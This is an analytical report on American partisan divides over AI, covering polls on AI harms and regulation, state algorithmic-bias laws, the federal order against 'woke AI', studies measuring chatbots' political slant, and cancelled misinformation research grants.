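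The misinformation question specifies political leaders, and Quinnipiac asked it less than three months after Donald Trump returned to office. Many Democrats probably had him in mind, so the 20-point gap may reflect views of Trump as much as views of AI. When YouGov asked about technology's effect on misinformation without mentioning politicians, 84% of adults were concerned, including vast majorities of both parties. Privacy concerned 83% of adults, again including vast majorities of both parties.

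Discrimination is the hardest harm to assess, because the screening questions never mention it. Someone could object to an algorithm reading their job application simply because they want a person to do it. The gap between the parties also grows as the subject gets closer to their older disputes, from 10 points for job applications to 12 for loans, 16 for health insurance claims and 19 for helping police identify suspects, where 49% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were uncomfortable. Opinions about insurers and the police probably account for some of that. More direct evidence comes from Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes studies of reasoning and behaviour. It found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, but conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

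The partisan divide over climate extends only partly to AI's environmental impact. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 2025 poll in which 72% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about that impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

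### Questions that pollsters asked twice

Quinnipiac repeated several of its April 2025 questions in March 2026, with the same method and the same president in office.

| Answer | April 2025: Democrats / Republicans (%) | Gap | March 2026: Democrats / Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 50 / 46 | 4 | 59 / 52 | 7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 60 / 53 | 7 | 70 / 61 | 9 |
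| AI will reduce job opportunities | 65 / 51 | 14 | 78 / 61 | 17 |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 81 / 69 | 12 | 84 / 67 | 17 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83 / 57 | 26 | 88 / 59 | 29 |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37 / 29 | 8 | 54 / 35 | 19 |

Every partisan gap grew, but most grew by 2 or 3 points, which is well within sampling error. Both parties became more pessimistic by a larger margin. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 13 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, and the share expecting harm to education rose by 10 and 8 points, respectively. If Republicans were taking their view of these harms from a president who promotes AI, their worry should have stalled or fallen.

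The clearest exception is the question about who leads AI development. Democrats became much more likely to say that these people do not represent them, and the partisan gap more than doubled. In 2026, 56% of Republicans said they did not know enough to answer. The sharpest sorting in this pair of polls is therefore over the people who lead AI development, similar to the growing partisan difference in OpenAI's reputation.

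Polls on human extinction allow a longer comparison. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Liberals were 3 points less concerned than conservatives in 2023 and 17 points more concerned in 2026, which is clearly sorting, though by ideology rather than party. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the party gap may be smaller.

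Liberals account for all of the change in worry about extinction from AI. About as many conservatives worry about it now as in 2023. On climate change, by contrast, much of the partisan gap opened because Republicans stopped believing that warming had begun. Advocates who want support from both parties still have a large conservative audience, but that audience has not grown in three years, even though AI improved greatly.

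The most recent national figure on this risk comes from the September Quinnipiac survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This total doesn't show whether the parties agree, since it could be 73% in every group or 90% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Among respondents, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

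Public opinion on AI catastrophe could also change fast, because the danger is still theoretical for most people. In a discussion of polling published by The Argument, a political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue prominent. After a disaster, many political elites would signal their positions within days, and voters who had never thought about the subject would learn their party's position along with the news.

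### Opinion on remedies

Voters divide less over remedies than one might guess from the regulation question. Much depends on how specific the remedy is.

In late September 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. The figures come from a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization. Earlier that month, *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll, measured whether likely voters put safety or innovation first.

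| Remedy or judgement | Poll and sample | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 88 | 59 | 29 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 45 | 32 | 13 |
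| Either ban them or require disclosure | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 86 | 83 | 3 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025, 3,605 adults | 36 | 54 | −18 |

On the political ads question, Democrats were more likely to want a ban and Republicans to want disclosure, but only 12% of each party wanted no federal rule. Quinnipiac's September survey found similarly broad support for safety standards. Among all adults, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. If Republicans are about three in ten adults, at least roughly 70% of them did not oppose the idea, even if every opponent was a Republican.

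Support for slower development is also substantial, though answers depend on the options offered. In the September survey, adults chose among four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Most Republicans said that AI is moving too fast, a milder position that people can hold without supporting a halt or any particular way of bringing one about.

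In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it very important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but the parties disagreed about the government's other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to prioritize limiting environmental harm. The parties split the same way on Pew's June 2026 question about leading the world in AI.

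People who agree about AI safety could still disagree about policy because of competition with China. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. A Republican can want AI under human control and still reject a slowdown for that reason, so a poll about control alone will overstate support for a pause. However, Trump has not persuaded most Republican voters that the pace is right, and they also seem unsure about his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Among Republicans, 42% thought he put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first, while 73% put safety first themselves.

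Trust in regulators is distinct from support for regulation. Anderson and Bishop report that Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than the United States (36%) to regulate AI effectively, while Republicans were more likely to trust the United States. Pew asked two months after Trump took office. Some Democrats may want federal rules despite distrusting his administration, while Republicans who trust it may see no need for new ones.

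### Neither party owns the issue

In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people in each party thought their own side would handle AI better, far fewer than would be expected if either party owned the issue. Republicans were more loyal in Fox's poll, which left few people undecided, but 13% of them still preferred the Democrats on AI. Independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%.

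Democrats led Republicans on AI by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's late September survey, but the same voters wanted Democrats to win the House of Representatives by 12 points, so there is little sign that voters saw AI as a Democratic issue. Of the seven issues in the survey, AI also had the lowest share of voters choosing Democrats and the lowest share choosing Republicans. Trump's approval on AI was similarly close to his overall approval. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, while 34% of Quinnipiac's voters approved of his performance as president.

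Neither party has a strong advantage with voters on AI, so both can compete for the issue. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, far more than preferred either party on the issue.

### Fear or remedy?

The evidence of partisan sorting is strongest for worry about human extinction, where the gap between liberals and conservatives grew by 20 points on a repeated question. Worry about jobs has grown in both parties and has been higher among Democrats throughout. The wide gap on misinformation comes from one question about political leaders, and the evidence on discrimination is too indirect to show whether views have sorted by party. Both parties worry about privacy and about AI's effect on children's thinking, with Republicans slightly more worried about children.

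The widest partisan gap, 29 points, is on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. It reflects less disagreement over remedies than its size suggests, because only 23% of Republicans said the government was doing enough, compared with 6% of Democrats. Another 18% of Republicans had no opinion, compared with 6% of Democrats. The difference in satisfaction accounts for 17 points of the gap, and the difference in having no opinion accounts for the other 12. The gap is about half the size of the one on whether the government is doing too little about climate change.

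Most people in both parties are afraid of AI to some degree, and most want rules for it, so neither fear nor support for rules explains the partisan split very well. Republicans and Democrats differ on how urgent the problem is, on whether competition with China is a reason to keep developing AI, and on how well a Republican administration is handling it. If views of the administration matter most, the gap on regulation should shrink, or even reverse, when a Democrat is president.

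## Algorithmic bias: state laws, "woke AI" and the measurement of political slant

Polls have asked about AI and discrimination too indirectly to show whether the public has divided along party lines over the issue. State legislators' votes are better evidence. Between 2019 and 2022, Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed some of the first American laws on biased algorithms. Republicans supported some of these laws and opposed others, and in one state they did both, a year apart.

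### What state legislators thought

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey with case studies to find out what triggers a party-line response to AI. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.

| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
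| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labour | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53 | 48 | 5 |
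| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28 | 31 | −3 |

Legislators in both parties worried about AI in general, but the parties disagreed about how formal regulation should be and about uses of AI related to policing and war, which already divided them.

The wide gaps are more trustworthy than the apparent agreement. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance, and a real difference of 10 points could go unnoticed. The few legislators who answer an email about AI policy probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

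### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues use the survey and the case studies to identify four partisan triggers:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties responded well to problems that seemed new, such as the secrecy of an algorithm. They fell back on party positions when someone described AI as worsening an old problem, such as racial injustice.
- **The policy tool.** Both parties could accept a duty to notify people. Tools that enlarged the government divided them, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.
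- **The people taking part.** Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups.
- **The policy subsystem.** This is the established set of institutions, interest groups and ideas around a field such as insurance or criminal justice. An AI bill that lands in a polarized field tends to inherit its divisions.

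Because AI is new and has uses in almost every field, advocates have some choice over which subject an AI bill appears to be about. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners pick the institution most likely to help them, such as a court instead of a legislature.

### Idaho drops bias for transparency

Some courts use algorithms to estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. In 2019 Idaho Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. In committee, one legislator denied that the tools discriminated. A witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers called the danger of bias theoretical and said that the existing cash bail system was the real injustice.

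Supporters then changed their argument. Chaney said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight an algorithm gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, he removed the requirement to prove that the tools were unbiased but kept the requirement to open their documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

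Other factors besides the new wording helped the bill. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting it. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so Republicans heard from an established industry that wanted regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. That example won over some opponents and moved the discussion from criminal justice to the government's own use of AI. Because these factors also helped, the unanimous vote can't show how much the switch from bias to transparency mattered.

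### Illinois asks employers about race

Illinois allows a better comparison because its legislature considered the same subject twice. In 2019 it required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. The bill passed the House committee without debate or witnesses, and both parties supported it on the floor.

A 2021 amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and new hires to a state department if they relied only on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. It had no enforcement mechanism, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as a minimal burden. Some legislators still objected that it would burden small businesses. The amendment passed, though a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

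Jacobson and colleagues suspect the 2019 agreement was partly an illusion. Republicans may have accepted notification because it implicitly endorsed the use of AI in hiring and might prevent stronger rules, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards those rules. One Democrat, Representative Flowers, warned that notification might do nothing about discrimination and give employers cover to use the systems.

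### Colorado votes both ways

In 2021 Colorado legislators voted along party lines to require insurers to test their pricing algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

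A year later Colorado stopped police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems while a working group developed policy. This was a much stronger measure than a duty to test and report, but some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one. Racial discrimination was one of several problems legislators discussed. Six academics supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. The police were divided, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause.

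The two Colorado votes do not fully fit the pattern in climate policy, where expensive remedies widened the partisan gap. Republicans divided over the facial recognition law, which halted purchases of the technology and mainly affected public bodies, but united against the law requiring insurers, an organized private industry, to do their own testing. In Illinois, they began to oppose a simple reporting duty once it concerned race. Partisan opposition therefore seems to depend less on the strength of a remedy than on who has to bear it and whether the bill is openly about race.

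The cases can't separate those two explanations because the racial framing, the industry's opposition and the absence of academics all occurred together in the insurance debate. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe proposals that partisan conflict killed. Their four triggers are a plausible account of how AI bills become partisan, but four case studies are too few to estimate how much each contributes.

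### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's next law, the AI Act of 2024, was much broader. It sought to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by imposing obligations on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). It never took effect. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn it. On 14 May the state replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. PYMNTS describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

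Democrats controlled the legislature that repealed the 2024 law, so the dispute over discrimination rules doesn't divide neatly by party. Business has kept up its pressure on the replacement law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between final rules and any duty to comply, or failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The state attorney general offered only a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

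The new law may not take effect on schedule. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold after xAI sued. The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October still kept the January date.

### The order against "woke AI"

Republicans' own complaint about AI bias is that developers build left-wing views into the technology. They gained an example in February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it had depicted Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

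In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covering the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that these models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

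The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with a memo on what it called "unbiased AI principles". Agencies then had difficulty turning the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, issued a contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. After two rounds of public comment, it had removed most of the references to unbiased AI principles, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Contractors must make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must hand over documents and testing methods on request. The government may also check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

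Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the government should test models for bias but that nobody knew what "ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they disliked.

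The Pentagon took a stricter approach. On 20 October, a day after the weaker clause became mandatory, it issued templates for soliciting and enforcing the principles in its own purchases. Harper reports that its memo described compliance as mandatory. The order remains in force, but how much a company must do to comply depends on which agency is buying.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would reach well beyond government contracts. Under it, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that complying with Colorado's law on AI discrimination could also be a violation. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a similar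 warning about laws in other states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its law by then.

The agency reasons that AI companies advertise their products as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answer available. It concludes that a company deceives consumers if it quietly steers answers towards some other goal. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect new media under the First Amendment. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of truth.

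### Two research questions under one word

"Bias" now refers both to discrimination, such as a hiring system marking down women or Black applicants, and to political slant, when a chatbot's answers tend to favour one side. The two can occur separately, since a model could describe gun control fairly and still mark down women's job applications.

The two parties have tended to complain about different kinds of bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) contrasts Trump's and Musk's complaints about "woke" AI with prominent Democrats' concern that models repeat racial and gender biases in the data people produce. Both complaints have research behind them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models linked negative traits to speakers of African American English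 or associated Muslims with violence. It also cites audits of political slant in Brazil, China, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Researchers therefore had reasons to study slant other than satisfying an American president, and some of the best-known audits predate his order.

Both questions arise when a company corrects a model for discrimination. If an image model draws nearly every doctor as a white man, its developer may train it to vary the people it shows. If the model applies the same correction to German soldiers in 1943, a critic can fairly call the result inaccurate. But correcting a hiring system that undervalues qualified women makes it more accurate. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal, as Rozen and Godoy report it, casts suspicion on efforts against discrimination without clearly separating these two situations.

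### Measuring slant with paired prompts

Researchers can measure slant by adapting a test for discrimination in which they submit two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They send the model two requests that differ only in political side, such as a request for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and a request for one against them. They then compare the answers for length, quality of argument, number of caveats and willingness to help. The model's score is the share of pairs, over many topics, that it handles equally well.

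Anthropic published an evaluation of this kind in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, in versions worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI checked whether the model gave its own political opinions, covered only one side or inflamed the user's view. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

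In both cases the company chose the questions, defined fairness and used its own model to grade the answers. A grading model with a slant may fail to detect the same slant in the answers. Equal treatment can also conflict with scientific accuracy, and the order on "woke AI" requires both neutrality and accuracy. For example, most Democrats blame human activities for global warming, while most Republicans do not. A chatbot that gave both views equal weight would do well on a test of balance but misrepresent the science.

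### Comparing models with legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues consider neutrality undefined, so they instead gave up to 43 models the same choices that American politicians, judges and voters had faced, and placed the models and people on shared scales.

For the comparison with Congress, they collected 1,221 floor votes by 1,327 members since 2007. They told each model to pretend to be a House member, described the bill and asked for a vote of yes, no or abstain. A statistical method placed politicians and models that voted alike close together. They repeated the exercise with Supreme Court cases and with survey questions that 60,000 voters had answered.

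| Comparison group | Material | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes | Spread across the space between the parties |
| Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | All to the left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy |
| Voters | 46 survey questions from 2022 | All on the Democratic side |

The models looked moderate compared with politicians but clearly liberal compared with voters. On individual issues, about half of their positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal slant was strongest on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the parties.

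Rewording the questions made little difference. Agreement between a model's original and new answers averaged about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was similar when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend. But when they asked for answers "as an LLM", several models refused to take sides, so part of the measured slant depends on forcing a choice that a chatbot might avoid in ordinary use.

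The choice of comparison group matters more than the wording. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when compared with Congress and among the most liberal when compared with voters. Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. These reversals make it hard to tell a government buyer which model is the most neutral. The Congress results also include a second scale, for civil rights, on which Aldahoul and colleagues call the models liberal. They describe this scale inconsistently, treating high scores as conservative but placing most models above the Republicans, so the result for voters is easier to trust.

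### Where the slant comes from

Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after tuning. On the 2022 voter questions, two of the untuned models were near the political centre and the third leaned Democratic. After tuning, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. The researchers dropped a fourth model because its untuned version always chose the first answer listed.

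Tuning is one of the main tools of alignment research, so a rule against slant could affect work that has no political purpose. The comparison doesn't show which part of tuning causes the shift. It could be the effort to prevent abusive answers, the opinions of the people who rate answers, or the examples the developers wrote. If later work traced the slant to a specific part, developers might be able to remove the slant without weakening protection against discrimination. The comparison also covered only three fairly old open models, so its results may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

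Slant in a model's answers doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In a separate randomized experiment by the same researchers, voters who discussed a policy with a model instructed to argue for one side moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that side. Models without that instruction had no detectable effect.

### What happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased

Accusing an AI of political slant can have consequences even if the slant itself has none. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim. Each person had a three-round conversation with a ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

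Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. The second read a stronger version with details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The third read about a bias with no political direction that AI companies try to correct, and the fourth, a control group, read nothing.

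People in the control group moved 1.20 points away from their mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the strong warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people reversed their view completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong warning.

Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the warnings worked on both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, though the difference could be due to chance. People who saw the strong warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

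Random assignment makes this good evidence that the warning caused the change. The result may not hold for politics in general, because the experiment used one model, covered only economic topics and measured opinions immediately after the conversation. ChatGPT kept most of its influence, whereas the vaccine corrections from the opposing party had no effect. Still, either party could weaken its supporters' trust in a chatbot by calling it partisan, whether or not the charge was true.

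### What voters want from AI

Voters are less divided over bias mitigation than officials are. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. Respondents rated how important four goals were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Goal | United States (average) | Germany (average) |
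|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias to treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans cared almost as much about reducing bias as about preventing harm, even though they were surveyed about a week after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. They were much less supportive of AI that promotes an ideal view of society, which is closer to what critics mean by "woke AI".

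Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that Democrats, like supporters of the Green Party in Germany, rated all four goals, including accuracy, higher than other people did. They had instead expected Republicans to accept safety measures but oppose efforts against bias. Support for reducing bias was more closely related to party in Germany than in the United States, where the public argument has been louder.

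The survey compared Democrats with everyone else, including independents who lean towards neither party, so it can't show exactly what Republicans thought. It was also run 16 months before the order on "woke AI", and its question described bias reduction in favourable terms. Repeating the survey could show whether Republican voters have since followed their leaders. If they have, their support should have fallen more for reducing bias than for preventing harm.

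### Did work on discrimination shrink?

States have mostly changed how they regulate algorithms rather than stopped regulating them. Idaho kept public access to risk assessment tools, so a defendant can inspect the algorithm, but it dropped the requirement to show that the tool treats groups equally. Colorado still regulates automated decisions about people, under a law that puts less weight on the technology itself.

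Companies that measure political slant have an easier time selling to the federal government, while those that reduce discriminatory answers could face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission if a proposed policy is adopted. These incentives favour research on slant, but they don't show that companies have already moved staff to it from work on discrimination.

Academic research on discrimination appears to have continued alongside the newer work on political slant, which uses many of the same methods. The newer work may have taken some of the attention that discrimination research would have received, but there is no count of papers, staff or grants over time that separates the two. The Trump administration's termination of federal grants in 2025 is a more direct test of whether politics reduced any research at all.

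## Misinformation: cancelled grants and a change of vocabulary

On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of American university research outside medicine, said it would no longer support some research on misinformation, and it began cancelling grants the same day. Republican politicians and activists had pressed for this, arguing for more than two years that research on false claims was a form of censorship. Voters had not asked for the change, since vast majorities of both parties told YouGov that they worried about technology's effect on misinformation.

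### How research came to be called censorship

The accusation centred on the Election Integrity Partnership, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) describes how the project worked in 2020, when she helped lead it. Analysts, mostly undergraduates, opened a file on each viral rumour about voting, such as a report of ballots in a dumpster. Outsiders could send tips, and the project invited both parties' national committees to do so. When a post seemed to break a platform's election rules in a significant way, the analysts sometimes sent the file to the platform. About two-thirds of the time the platform did nothing, and otherwise it usually added a label.

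In late 2022 Mike Benz, a former Trump official, began describing the project as a government plot that had censored 22 million tweets. According to DiResta, that number came from a post-election count of tweets that spread the biggest rumours. Elon Musk and several journalists repeated the accusation. Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed researchers. In May 2023 America First Legal, an organization run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stanford, DiResta and others on behalf of a right-wing publisher and a Louisiana activist, Jill Hines.

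The Observatory's founding director left that November, and in 2024 Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person group would do no more research on elections. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) describes millions of dollars in legal fees at Stanford and other institutions, and difficulty raising money for the Observatory's work. Jordan responded, "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said that its child safety work would continue.

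The Observatory therefore stopped studying elections, which had become a partisan subject, but continued to study child safety, which both parties support. Republicans had no control over federal grants, because a Democrat was president throughout, but subpoenas and lawsuits were enough to make the work expensive and deter donors.

### The researchers' reply and the critics' case

Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the America First Legal suit in July 2026, after the plaintiffs obtained documents from the researchers. He found no factual basis for concluding that the project had coerced any platform into censoring the plaintiffs. Doughty was not an obvious ally of the researchers, since in a related case in 2023 he had barred much of the federal government from talking to social media companies.

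An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 24 November 2026. DiResta (2026), in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, quotes the court's finding that the project never communicated with Facebook about Hines. DiResta was a defendant and writes from that perspective, but the quoted passages support her on the facts. The court ruled that Hines lacked standing because she had not shown that the defendants caused her injury, so it did not decide whether a similar project could ever violate the constitutional right to free speech.

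Critics have a stronger case against the government than against the students. A company may find it hard to refuse when its regulators ask it to remove a lawful post. If the request came through a university, the person whose post disappeared might never learn who had made it, and so could not prove standing to sue. Researchers also have to judge what is false while the evidence is still incomplete, and political parties have an interest in influencing that judgement. In September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the Election Integrity Partnership a list of more than 200 web pages and posts.

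Some judges took the complaint about government seriously. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by Missouri and Louisiana against the Biden administration, also for lack of standing. Three justices dissented. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes them as describing "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials against people with disfavoured views about COVID-19.

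That suit ended in a settlement in March 2026. The settlement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from coercing social media companies to remove content, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026). The government did not admit wrongdoing, and the decree protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and posts by the two states' officials, as Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* points out. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) nevertheless presented the settlement as establishing that the government had censored Americans.

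The settlement is also weak evidence about what happened under Biden, because by 2026 the defendant agreed with the plaintiffs. When the Trump administration settled a second suit, one of its officials said in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department settles lawsuit* (2026) that government-encouraged censorship had "suppressed wide swaths of protected speech".

### What the National Science Foundation cancelled

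The National Science Foundation explained its new rule in *Updates on priorities* (2025), citing an order that Trump had signed on his first day in office. It would not fund research aimed at combating misinformation if it could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights in a way that advances "a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". The wording leaves room for other research on false information, but the agency listed misinformation among the subjects of the awards it was ending, alongside environmental justice and DEI. It refused to hear appeals because it had accused no one of misconduct. The National Institutes of Health had already cut grants on vaccine hesitancy.

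Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* counted about 430 grants in the first wave of cancellations. Nearly two dozen, or about 5%, concerned disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems or a cybersecurity scholarship programme. Misinformation research alone was probably a smaller share, unless one also counts the cancelled work on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

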